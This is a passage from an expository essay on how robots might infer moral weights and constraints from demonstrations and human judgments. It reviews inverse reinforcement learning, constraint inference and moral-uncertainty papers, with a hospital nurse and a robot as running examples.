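The ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to repeat the nurse's trip on the same ward, where any weight above 4 will do. Skalse and colleagues find that such ambiguity is also harmless for most kinds of data in a fixed environment, if the aim is only to compute the best policy. It becomes a problem when the robot moves to another building, and the main reason for learning a reward function was to use it in new settings like this.

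The standard remedy is to observe behaviour in varied environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for logistic demonstrators, behaviour in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity, as does behaviour under two different discount factors, where the aims are the same but the degree of patience differs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that links inverse reinforcement learning to economists' work on inferring preferences from choices, reports a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer reliably even when the data don't fully determine it, if the environments differ enough.

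*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose environments so that the expert needs to give as few demonstrations as possible. Its algorithms suit cases where changing the environment is easier than collecting demonstrations. For example, a hospital could close a corridor for a night but could hardly vary how lightly its patients sleep.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward function from the set compatible with the observed behaviour. This makes the choice explicit and repeatable, which is better than leaving it to an algorithm's defaults, but a different rule would still give a different weight.

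### Preferences or mistakes

All of this assumes a known link between what the nurse wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. At least three combinations fit the nurse:

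- She wants the patient to sleep and is good at acting on what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to wake the patient and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Each of these combinations of planner and reward function predicts every step she takes, on this ward and any other, so observing her on more wards doesn't show which is right. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Without assumptions about the planner, a robot that tries to serve her wishes can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

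A preference for simpler explanations hardly helps a learner distinguish the kind nurse from the malicious but incompetent one, however ridiculous the second hypothesis seems. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for the most general definition of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the nurse's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "She follows this routine" adds almost nothing to the description, so it is among the shortest explanations available. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for the kind nurse into one for the malicious nurse, so the two programs are almost the same length.

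They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include that difference. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and sometimes in the same person from one conversation to the next.

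The proof has a loophole, since somebody could design a programming language in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The argument about minus signs is the stronger half of the paper, because it doesn't need the conjecture and works in any language where negation adds little to a program's length.

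Their poker example illustrates the problem. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her call is consistent with both explanations. A friend could tell which is right by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming a great deal about how people behave.

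Armstrong and Mindermann think assumptions like the friend's can also solve the problem. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions". A designer can build some of these into the learner. The logistic model is a crude example, because many human errors are systematic rather than random. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences. They also mention a method that starts from the logistic model and adjusts it to fit people's systematic irrationality.

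Other researchers add different data, such as people's stated preferences, although these also need interpreting. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a method that infers preferences from the state in which people leave a room. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody made an effort to avoid it, whereas dust on the vase isn't evidence of a preference, because dust gathers without any effort. On a ward, felt pads under the chair legs would similarly suggest that someone cares about noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining sources reduces ambiguity when the sources are ambiguous in different ways, but in a fixed environment, they note, most sources seem to share similar ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also still applies to the felt pads, because the robot has to assume that people put effort into things they want.

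The argument shows that a robot cannot learn values from behaviour without assumptions. In practice, the assumptions needed to tell whether someone wants an outcome or wants to avoid it are modest, and almost everyone accepts them. For example, we can assume that nurses aren't trying to wake their patients. But a moral weight depends on how strong a preference is, and assumptions about strength, such as the value of β, are much harder to defend.

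### Inferring limits instead of weights

The nurse may be following a rule rather than weighing anything. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simple goal plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more compactly than an elaborate reward function. Constraint inference usually assumes the goal is known and infers the constraints. Liu and colleagues explain that if both were unknown, many combinations of goal and constraints would fit the same demonstrations.

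Suppose the observer assumes that the nurse wants the shortest route, which is 10 metres. She didn't take it, so the observer infers that something on that route must be off limits, but still doesn't know whether it is the patient's bedside, the doorway or the whole corridor. A learner can explain her behaviour perfectly by forbidding everything she didn't do.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) show how this happens in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They treat the inference as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows, and the constraint player then revises the constraint to penalise whatever the policy does and the expert doesn't. Many training methods keep some randomness in the policy, so it may visit any place it can reach. The constraint player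 therefore does best by forbidding every place the expert never went. A robot trained this way would treat the linen room as forbidden because the nurse had no reason to go there.

Their remedy is to learn from several tasks that share one limit. If another nurse fetches sheets from the linen room, the learner can no longer treat the room as forbidden. They tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot on ten tasks in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty, which makes the walls a little like an intangible constraint. The learner had no access to the real maze and had to infer the walls from the experts' routes.

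A constraint learned from demonstrations of a single task included nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and taking their average or maximum also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the maze. However, the experts were programs that had learned with the true constraint, so they all respected the same limit, which ten nurses might not do.

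Kim and colleagues also prove when the demonstrations identify the limit exactly. The learner needs as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of a state and an action, and the limit must reduce the reward each expert can earn. For a ward represented as a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves in each, the learner would need 400 experts, each behaving optimally on a different task.

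They think this is too strong a requirement and prove a weaker guarantee. If the tasks all come from one fixed distribution and the learner sees enough of them, its policies will on average come close to the experts' in both reward and safety on new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows only slowly with the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The guarantee covers only new tasks from that distribution, so a robot trained on daytime deliveries would have no guarantee at night.

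Some parts of a limit can't be learned for a different reason. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generate alternatives that would meet the robot's objective better than each demonstrated route, and reason that each alternative must break the unknown limit somewhere. To be sure that a particular spot is forbidden, the learner needs an alternative in which that spot is the only doubtful one. A robot that moves at most half a metre per time step can't reach the middle of a forbidden area without also stopping nearer the edge, so the learner can't be sure that the middle itself is forbidden.

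Chou and colleagues prove that the spots a learner can be sure are forbidden all lie in an outer shell of the forbidden area, no thicker than one step. If the area is 4 metres square and each step is half a metre, the shell covers at most 7 of the 16 square metres. If the robot moves continuously, the shell shrinks to the area's boundary.

Knowing the boundary is enough to keep a robot out of the area, but it doesn't help the robot learn moral weights. Demonstrators who never enter the area provide no evidence about whether some breaches are worse than others, such as whether filming at the bedside is worse than glancing through the door.

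The demonstrator's goal also limits what the learner can find out. When the goal is to take the shortest path, a straight walk has no shorter alternative, so the learner can infer nothing from it about the places on either side. In one example, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped forbidden area in a grid of 25 squares, which allows about 33.5 million forbidden areas. After four demonstrations, 256 candidates remained when the learner used only the squares the demonstrators had crossed. When it also reasoned about shorter routes, three remained, and no further task could distinguish between them.

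Their simulator test with human drivers raised the same problem as the nurse's errors. People don't drive optimally, so a route with a slightly lower cost than the driver's might still be safe. Chou and colleagues treated routes with a cost more than 10 per cent below the driver's as certainly unsafe, and gave other lower-cost routes a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as the costs became equal. The 10 per cent margin serves much the same purpose as β, and here too the researchers chose the value.

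### Whether a limit tells a robot more than a penalty

A nurse who always takes a detour around sleeping patients may be following a rule against passing them, or she may treat each pass as equivalent to walking an extra 50 metres. Both explanations fit her behaviour on her own ward equally well. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why one might treat them as the same. A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a penalty, so an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method could recover a reward function that already includes the penalty.

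The explanations predict different behaviour when the surroundings change. If building work lengthens the detour to 100 metres, a nurse who treats each pass as equivalent to 50 metres of walking will walk past the patient, but one who follows a rule against it won't. Predictions for soft limits also differ, because the penalty that a given cap implies varies with the surroundings, as in the earlier corridor example. Kim and colleagues rescale the learned constraint for each task to allow for this variation, which they give as a reason why running an ordinary inverse method on the pooled demonstrations isn't enough.

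Chou and colleagues also object to penalties because, if the observer doesn't know the task's objective, a driver's swerve could be an attempt to avoid a penalty, a better route for the task, or both. Their method therefore assumes that the objective is known, which is a strong assumption when the demonstrator is a nurse. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need this assumption. According to Kim and colleagues, its method treats any behaviour as unsafe unless it is a blend of behaviours that somebody has shown to be safe. They object that a robot limited in this way might do very badly on a new task.

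Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the comparison more precise in a theoretical study, *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask whether a learner can avoid the heavy computation that constraint inference usually needs by putting the constraint inside the reward function. They report that this saves computation, but the result carries over less well to new environments.

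*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that limits learned from one system don't always transfer to another either. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. Suppose a nurse pushes a trolley too long to turn round in the corridor. Once she enters, she has to pass the sleeping patient, so she stays out. A learner would conclude that the corridor entrance is forbidden. A small robot that could turn round before reaching the patient would then avoid the corridor needlessly. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations with differently built systems and keeping only what their inferred limits have in common.

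Learning a limit is therefore better than learning a penalty if the demonstrators actually follow limits. To check whether they do, researchers need demonstrations from settings where following a limit and weighing a penalty would lead to different choices. Without such demonstrations, researchers have to assume one or the other.

### From what people do to what they should do

Even a perfect method would recover only the weights of the people observed, and those people have faults. Kasenberg thinks it obvious that observation can't be the only way to learn moral norms, because people don't always do what is right. He doubts that even the method's enthusiasts disagree. He also wrote a longer critique with Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz.

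He is more worried about what a reward function leaves out. Whether a tenant owes rent today depends on whether they have already paid this month, but a standard reward function depends only on the last action and the states just before and after it. Designers could add the whole past to the state, but the problem would then be far too large to solve. Promises also depend on the past. Nothing visible on the ward at two in the morning shows that the nurse told a patient at ten that she would look in again. *ILCL* (2025) addresses part of this problem by inferring limits in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

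Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. In their version, "ought" refers to the nurse's own reward function. Knowing that function would still not be enough to know what is moral, because her preferences could be morally wrong.

The best reply is that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't simply copy people. A robot that infers a weight of 6.2 metres from the nurse's nine detours in ten will take the detour every time. It treats her lapses as errors, so it meets her own standard more consistently than she does. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding random noise to their simulated experts' actions. The learned policy earned more reward than the noisy experts and was just as safe.

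It was no safer than the experts, though, because of how the method sets the permitted amount of violation. When Kim and colleagues learn from a single task, they set that amount to the expert's own level of violation. If a hospital's porters wake three patients a week, the robot is allowed to wake three a week too. When Kim and colleagues learn from several tasks, they set the permitted amount to zero and assume that the experts stay within that limit on average, which the porters don't.

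Random errors tend to cancel out over many recordings, but shared habits, such as night porters banging doors, don't. Somebody has to decide whether the banging is a mistake, which is why Kasenberg wants robots to learn from explicit moral instruction as well as from observation. A hospital could instead film only the staff whom patients rate as quiet, but then the weight given to sleep would depend more on the patients' ratings than on the recordings.

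## Simulated agents that infer constraints and trade them off

In a simulation, researchers can define the penalty themselves, generate behaviour that takes it into account, and test whether a learner that sees only the behaviour can recover the penalty. They can't check a weight inferred from a real nurse this way, because nobody knows the true weight.

### From forbidden squares to neural networks

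Scobee and Sastry's method builds a list of hard constraints one at a time. It starts from a known goal, such as keeping the route short, and works out which routes a demonstrator with that goal would probably take. It then finds the single ban that would rule out the largest share of those routes without ruling out any that the demonstrators took. It adds that ban and repeats the search until another ban would hardly improve the fit. The method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next ban without planning further ahead. Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two bans rule out at least 75 per cent as much as the best possible pair would, and that this guarantee never falls below about 63 per cent as the list grows.

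One test used a grid of 81 squares and 100 simulated demonstrations. The bans the method found were all real, but it missed some others, including one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so hardly any route would have gone that way even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but it left out some of the squares the obstacle covered and banned three that were free.

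The method does not distinguish between physical and intangible constraints. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. In the recordings, both constraints appear as things that a generic car model allows but the car never does. The method also needs every demonstration to obey the limit, so if one recorded driver speeds, it can no longer learn the speed limit.

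*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network that classifies each combination of state and action as allowed or forbidden. This made the approach work for simulated robots that move continuously, including the four-legged Ant, whose state consists of 113 numbers. The limit the learner had to infer was a line behind the starting point that the robot must not cross. The learner matched the expert, but so did a variant of an existing imitation method.

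Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned limits to other robots, including an Ant with two disabled legs. The new robots did as well as an expert when they used the limit from Anwar and colleagues' method. Robots using the limit from the imitation method never breached the true limit, so they would look perfect if only breaches were counted. But they earned less reward than a robot with no limit, apparently because the learned limit ruled out far too much.

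### Learning how much a breach costs

A list of bans contains no moral weights, because no gain can outweigh a ban. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, extended the approach to soft constraints. They assume that the learner already knows the reward for the task, and that the demonstrators follow a reward that also includes penalties:

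learned reward = known reward − penalty

They call the penalty the residual reward. It is a weighted sum of features, so if φ counts how often each feature occurs on a trip and ω lists the weights, the trip's total penalty is ω·φ. The learner adjusts ω to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, assuming that a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The direction in which it should adjust the weights is

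∇L(ω) = E_model[φ] − E_demo[φ]

The first term is the average feature count on the trips the current model predicts, and the second is the average in the demonstrations. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model predicts 1.5 blue squares per trip while the demonstrators average 0.2. The difference is 1.3, so the penalty for blue squares rises until the model also predicts 0.2.

This update has the same form as the one for a Lagrange multiplier, with the demonstrators' rate of breaches in place of the budget. The learner calculates the penalty that would make a robot breach the limit as often as the demonstrators did. The penalty is in the same units as the task's reward, so it is a moral weight in the sense used here.

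Glazier and colleagues tested the method on 9-by-9 grids. The learner had 92 features, one for each of the 81 squares, 8 directions of movement and 3 colours (blue, green and none). A straight move subtracted 4 points, a diagonal move subtracted about 5.7, and reaching the goal added 10. Each breach of a planted constraint subtracted 50 points, as much as 12.5 straight moves. One action in ten failed, and the robot then moved at random.

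To score the learner, they converted each penalty *p* into a probability that something is constrained:

ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*p* − σ)/σ))

Here σ measures how much the rewards vary, pooled over the known and learned versions of the grid. A penalty of zero gives a ζ of 0.27, and a penalty of 1.4σ gives 0.6. A false positive is a nonexistent constraint whose estimated ζ exceeds the true value by more than a set threshold. A false negative is a real constraint whose estimated ζ falls below the true value by more than the threshold. The evaluation also compared the learner's routes with the demonstrated ones.

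They ran the test on ten sets of 100 demonstrations, with randomly generated grids. Both kinds of error fell sharply with more demonstrations. With the threshold at 0.2, the learner almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist and rarely underestimated a real one, even with fairly few demonstrations. They also ran Scobee and Sastry's original test, which has only hard constraints and no failed actions. The new method did better than the old one with few demonstrations and about equally well with many.

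These scores are good evidence that the learner found the right limits, but weak evidence that it found the right weights, because ζ barely changes once a penalty is large. Doubling the penalty from 5σ to 10σ raises ζ only from 0.98 to just over 0.999.

The demonstrations also give little information about the size of a penalty. Avoiding a single forbidden square on a straight path requires two diagonal moves instead of two straight ones, which lowers the score by about 3.3 points. If actions never failed, an optimal demonstrator would make that detour for any penalty above 3.3, just as the nurse would take hers for any *w* above 4. The chance of failure adds some information, because a larger penalty makes it worth staying further from the square.

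Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, presented the same learning method again but counted only false positives. They now considered the false negative rate "not a meaningful metric", because demonstrations may contain no information about squares that no sensible route goes near. It would be unfair to blame the learner for those omissions, but for a hospital robot a missed limit is usually the worse error. A robot that learned from trips between the pharmacy and the wards would have no evidence that the staff changing room was off limits, and the false positive rate would not reveal the gap.

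### Working out how serious each breach is

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method meant to recover penalties of different sizes from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. A person sorts the recorded trips into groups, from best to worst, and the learner looks for penalties that would explain the ranking. Papadimitriou and Brown apply the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model for such comparisons, to each trip's average reward per step. It has the same logistic form as the earlier model of the nurse's choices.

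A ranking doesn't show how much worse one trip is than another. The method therefore subtracts a margin from the preferred trip's score, so that trip needs a larger lead in reward to count as better.

In one simulation, a robot crosses an area with two forbidden regions, one carrying a penalty of 10 and the other a penalty of 100. The learner received 60 good trips, 60 bad ones and 60 very bad ones. It identified both constraints without margins, but needed the margins to capture how much worse the second was. The estimates improved considerably when Papadimitriou and Brown also specified that the gap between bad and very bad trips was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

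The figure of four came from the true rewards, which the researchers had written themselves. They tried a range of margins and kept those that gave gaps close to the true ones. A hospital has no true rewards, so someone there would have to say how many times worse it is to film a patient undressing than to block a doorway. That answer would already contain much of the moral weighting that the robot was supposed to learn.

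They also used two simulated running robots to test whether the new method could find where a forbidden region begins. The new method's mean squared errors were 0.073 and 0.20, while an earlier method's were 69.7 and 103.4. The earlier method therefore missed by roughly 8 and 10 units, which put the boundary near the robots' starting points. However, the comparison is uneven because the new method was given 100 trips labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the earlier method was given 200 trips presented as good, some of which broke the limit. Much of the improvement may come from the labels.

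### Combining the goal with the constraints

A robot that has learned a constraint still has to decide when the task should take priority. Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) studied this with Pac-Man in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. Players can earn points by eating ghosts. One policy learned from demonstrations to leave the ghosts alone, while another maximised the score. A selector, trained by trial and error, chose which policy to follow in each situation. An observer could see which policy was in control at any moment.

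Glazier and colleagues point out that this design doesn't produce an explicit set of constraints that designers could transfer to another setting, and that it doesn't necessarily find the best joint solution. A hospital robot that switched between a fast policy and a considerate one might set off through the ward, switch halfway and turn back, passing the same sleeping patients twice.

Glazier and colleagues (2021) compare three ways of combining a policy that pursues the goal with one that also respects the learned constraints. The greedy method takes the action with the highest value under either policy. The weighted average method mixes the two policies' probabilities for each action and samples an action from the result. The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention shifts between considerations while preferences build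 up.

A student choosing lunch illustrates the psychological model. A burrito scores 5 for taste and 1 for health, a salad scores 1 and 5, and vegetable pasta scores 2 and 3. At each moment the student thinks about either taste or health and compares each dish with the average of the other two. When she thinks about taste, the burrito gains 3.5, the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta loses 1. The running totals fade slightly over time, and similar dishes suppress each other. Because her attention shifts at random, she may choose differently on another day.

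Psychologists have found that people often favour a middle option over two extremes, a pattern called the compromise effect. Glazier and colleagues use a three-action example to show that a weighted average can't reproduce it. In a hospital, the actions could be taking the service corridor, the day-room route or the ward.

| Action | Probability under the goal policy | Probability under the constraint policy | Weighted average, equal weights |
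|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (service corridor) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 (day room) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 (ward) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Both policies give the middle action a probability of 1/3, so every weighted average does too. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them always has a probability of 1/3 or more. The middle action can therefore tie for most likely, but it can never be more likely than both of the others.

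The paper's equations, as printed, do not seem to support its claim that the psychological model can favour the middle action if attention goes to the goal 55 per cent of the time. When attention is on the goal, action 1 loses 1/4, action 3 gains 1/4 and action 2 does not change. Attention to the constraints reverses the signs, which still leaves action 2 unchanged. Because action 2 is equally similar to the other two, their effects on it cancel out. Its total stays at zero, and one of the extremes always finishes ahead. Psychologists' versions of the theory usually add random noise at each step, which could let the middle action win.

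The paper also proves that the psychological model can reproduce any pattern of choices if it is allowed as many considerations as actions. This makes it more flexible than a weighted average, but it also means that a good fit to people's choices would not be strong evidence that people decide this way.

Glazier and colleagues ran the methods on 100 random grids, with 200 demonstrations for each, and varied the weight on the constraints from none to all. At every setting, the psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average and broke fewer constraints. This may be partly because it behaves less randomly. When all the weight is on the constraints, the weighted average still picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, while the psychological model always takes the action with the highest value under the constraint policy.

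Despite the paper's title, none of these tests shows that the agents make trade-offs like humans. The demonstrations came from value iteration, an algorithm that calculates an optimal policy, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with human decision makers for later. They chose the psychological model because it captures ways people are irrational, but its advantage over the weighted average in the tests was that it came closer to the optimal solver.

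### Dividing influence between moral theories

Designers might want to combine moral theories as well as learned constraints. In the work on moral uncertainty mentioned earlier, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents that divide influence between rival moral theories. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. They tested the agents on gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. The utilitarian reward function depends on the number of deaths, while the deontological one penalizes harm that the agent itself causes.

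The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add up the results. As an invented example, suppose five people are on the main track and both theories have a credence of one half. Diverting the trolley saves a net four lives, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the deontological theory subtracts 1 for causing a death, diverting scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the agent diverts. If it subtracts 10, diverting scores 2 − 5 = −3 and the agent does nothing. Deontological ethics doesn't determine whether the number should be 1 or 10.

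Ecoffet and Lehman propose two alternatives. One is Nash voting, in which the theories act as players with voting budgets proportional to their credences, and each learns to vote to best serve its own aims. This removes the need for a common scale. However, when two theories disagree about a single choice, each does best by using its whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence wins no matter how many people are on the track.

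Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and then weights them by credence. This allows compromise and takes some account of how much is at stake, but options that no theory favours can change the outcome. In the trolley example, suppose the agent could also kill 300 people. The utilitarian scores are now −5 for doing nothing, −1 for diverting and −300 for the massacre, with a standard deviation of about 140. The utilitarian advantage of diverting, which saves four lives, is therefore only 4/140, or about 0.03. If the deontological theory gives 0 for doing nothing and −1 for either way of killing, its standard deviation is about 0.47, and the penalty for diverting is 1/0.47, or about 2.1. The agent would let five people die unless it had a credence of more than about 98 per cent in utilitarianism, even though neither theory recommends the massacre.

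Ecoffet and Lehman found that dividing influence among moral theories could curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following only one. But people wrote the reward functions and set the credences. The experiments show how a robot could act on moral weights it is given, but they don't settle where those weights should come from.

### Learning what values mean and how much they count

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the weights from behaviour, along with what each value means in practice. First, people compare examples on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, and the learner uses these comparisons to infer a reward function for each value. The learner then infers from a particular person's choices how much weight that person gives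 to each value.

Their running example has two routes. A short trip through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

city centre: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6
motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, although it scores worse on the value that supposedly matters more to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units of measurement. If a different unit for fuel halved the sustainability scores, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would go through the city under the same 2:1 weighting.

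The method assumes that somebody has already listed the relevant values and that everyone understands them similarly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, since fairness might mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. The method also assumes that people choose rationally and add up values with positive weights. Both test cases are simulations, one about firefighters and the other about choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the second, the values tend to rise and fall together, which makes their weights harder to identify. The same problem would arise in a hospital if the quietest route were usually also the most private one.

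### Learning limits without breaking them

Many of these learners need to see or try forbidden behaviour. Anwar and colleagues' robots learn by trial and error, and Papadimitriou and Brown's method requires examples of bad trips. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital could hardly film patients undressing to teach a robot not to film them.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only demonstrations that respect the limit. The learner first uses these to model how the robot moves, then looks for places where the demonstrator could apparently have earned more reward by acting slightly differently. If the demonstrator was doing as well as possible, a constraint must have ruled out the better action, just as the cap on disturbance held the corridor robot at 1 metre per second. Like Chou and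 colleagues' method, the learner also treats higher-reward alternatives to the demonstrations as evidence of what the limit forbids. Chou and colleagues needed to know in advance how the system moves, but this learner generates the alternatives with its own model, without any robot having to carry them out.

Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated robot control tasks, their method is safer and needs less data than existing methods that learn from stored recordings. It still relies on demonstrators who respect the limit and otherwise perform close to optimally. For example, a night porter who takes a longer route to chat would appear to be avoiding something forbidden.

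The method doesn't measure moral weights. When a neural network represents the limit, Zhang and colleagues replace the true Lagrange multipliers with approximate ones, because these make training more stable. They set a maximum value, and the formula gives exactly half of it at the edge of the forbidden region. That value would be the same whether the limit protects a patient's privacy or the paint on a door frame.

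### Who supplies the features

These experiments show that a learner can recover planted constraints if its features include those the constraints depend on. They don't test whether it would find those features by itself. In Papadimitriou and Brown's experiment with two forbidden regions, two of the robot's four features recorded whether it was in one of those regions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of named values.

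Neural networks need less help. Anwar and colleagues' network had to learn which of the many numbers describing Ant mattered, but the relevant one, position, was already among them. When the researchers transferred the limit to a simpler robot, they retrained the network on position alone because the other measurements were specific to Ant.

Even when the learner has the right features, it may not be able to tell from one environment which of them carries the penalty. Suppose the six blue squares in one of Glazier and colleagues' grids each carry a penalty of 50. The learner could assign the penalty to the colour or to the six squares individually, since either assignment explains the demonstrations equally well. Its update rule favours the colour, because the count for blue is the sum of the counts for the six squares. If the weights start at zero and the squares are equally tempting, the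 colour receives 6/7 of the penalty, about 43 points, and each square's own weight receives the remaining 7.

This may help explain why learned constraints transferred well in the 2022 paper. Glazier and colleagues trained a learner on 50 demonstrations in one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares, and gave it 50 more demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, learners that kept their old weights improved faster and ended with a higher average reward than learners that started from scratch.

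Without the colour features, the learner would have to assign the whole penalty to the six squares. It would still reproduce the demonstrations in the first grid, but in the next grid it would avoid six harmless squares and walk across the blue ones until new demonstrations corrected it.

The same thing could happen on a ward where nurses keep away from open doors. A robot with features for its location but none for whether a door is open might learn to avoid rooms 4 and 9, because their doors were open during the recordings. The robot would pass a test that night if the same two doors were open.

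## Human judgments as the training signal

A robot trained only on recordings must guess why nurses avoid rooms 4 and 9. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by asking people what a robot should do and training it on their answers. People can also judge situations that nobody has recorded.

### Twelve situations at a lift

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that brings together people with a stake in robotics, tried this with a delivery robot that needs a lift. In its survey question, the robot can't share the lift with anyone for safety reasons, so a physical constraint creates a problem of courtesy. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes the pilot study, in which eight people considered twelve versions of the scene online. The person at the lift was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, and was either waiting or already inside. The robot's mail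 was either urgent or not. For each version, the respondents ranked four behaviours:

- The robot lets the person go first and says it will take the next lift.
- It stands by the lift and does nothing.
- It says it has urgent mail and asks the person to get out.
- It explains that its errand is urgent and asks whether the person is in a hurry.

The researchers turned these rankings into rewards. A learner tried different behaviours in each scene and received the largest reward for the one respondents found most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they found least appropriate. It continued until it reliably chose the top-ranked behaviour. The researchers then programmed a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage, to work out which of the twelve scenes was closest to its own situation and respond accordingly.

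When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, and they thought doing nothing was worst. When it wasn't urgent, they preferred the robot to give way and thought refusing was worst. Neither the wheelchair nor the heavy box changed the preferred response, so two rules would cover everything the robot learned. Trial and error added little because each scene involved one decision, which the survey had already settled. The robot also learned no moral weight, so it couldn't tell how urgent the mail must be before asking becomes better than giving way.

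Eight people are enough to show that the method works, but too few to reveal much about what people in general want. Even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed, the share of the population that agrees could be as low as 69 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The finding about wheelchairs is even weaker, because eight rankings of four behaviours could easily miss a modest difference.

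Survey respondents' favourite behaviour for urgent mail also leaves the decision to the person at the lift. The survey didn't cover what the robot should do if that person is in a hurry too. AJung Moon, one of the researchers, concludes that robots may need to negotiate with people more than they need fixed principles. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on one popular answer.

### From verdicts to a principle

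In an unfamiliar situation, the lift robot can only use the nearest of its twelve scenes. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wanted a robot to learn a principle that would cover new cases. Keats's *Designing a Moral Machine* describes the small humanoid they deployed in 2010 to make sure older people at home took their medication. Ethicists supply examples of acceptable behaviour, from which a learning program derives a general rule.

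The Andersons explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* that the robot has three duties: to prevent harm, to help the patient benefit from the medicine and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding a patient too often or reporting them to a doctor too soon would violate the third duty. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) explain in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that in GenEth, the Andersons' system for learning such principles, each action usually gets a whole number from −2 to 2 for each duty. The number is positive if the action fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it.

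Suppose a patient refuses first an antibiotic and then a vitamin pill. The scores here are invented.

| Case and action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: remind again | 1 | 1 | −1 |
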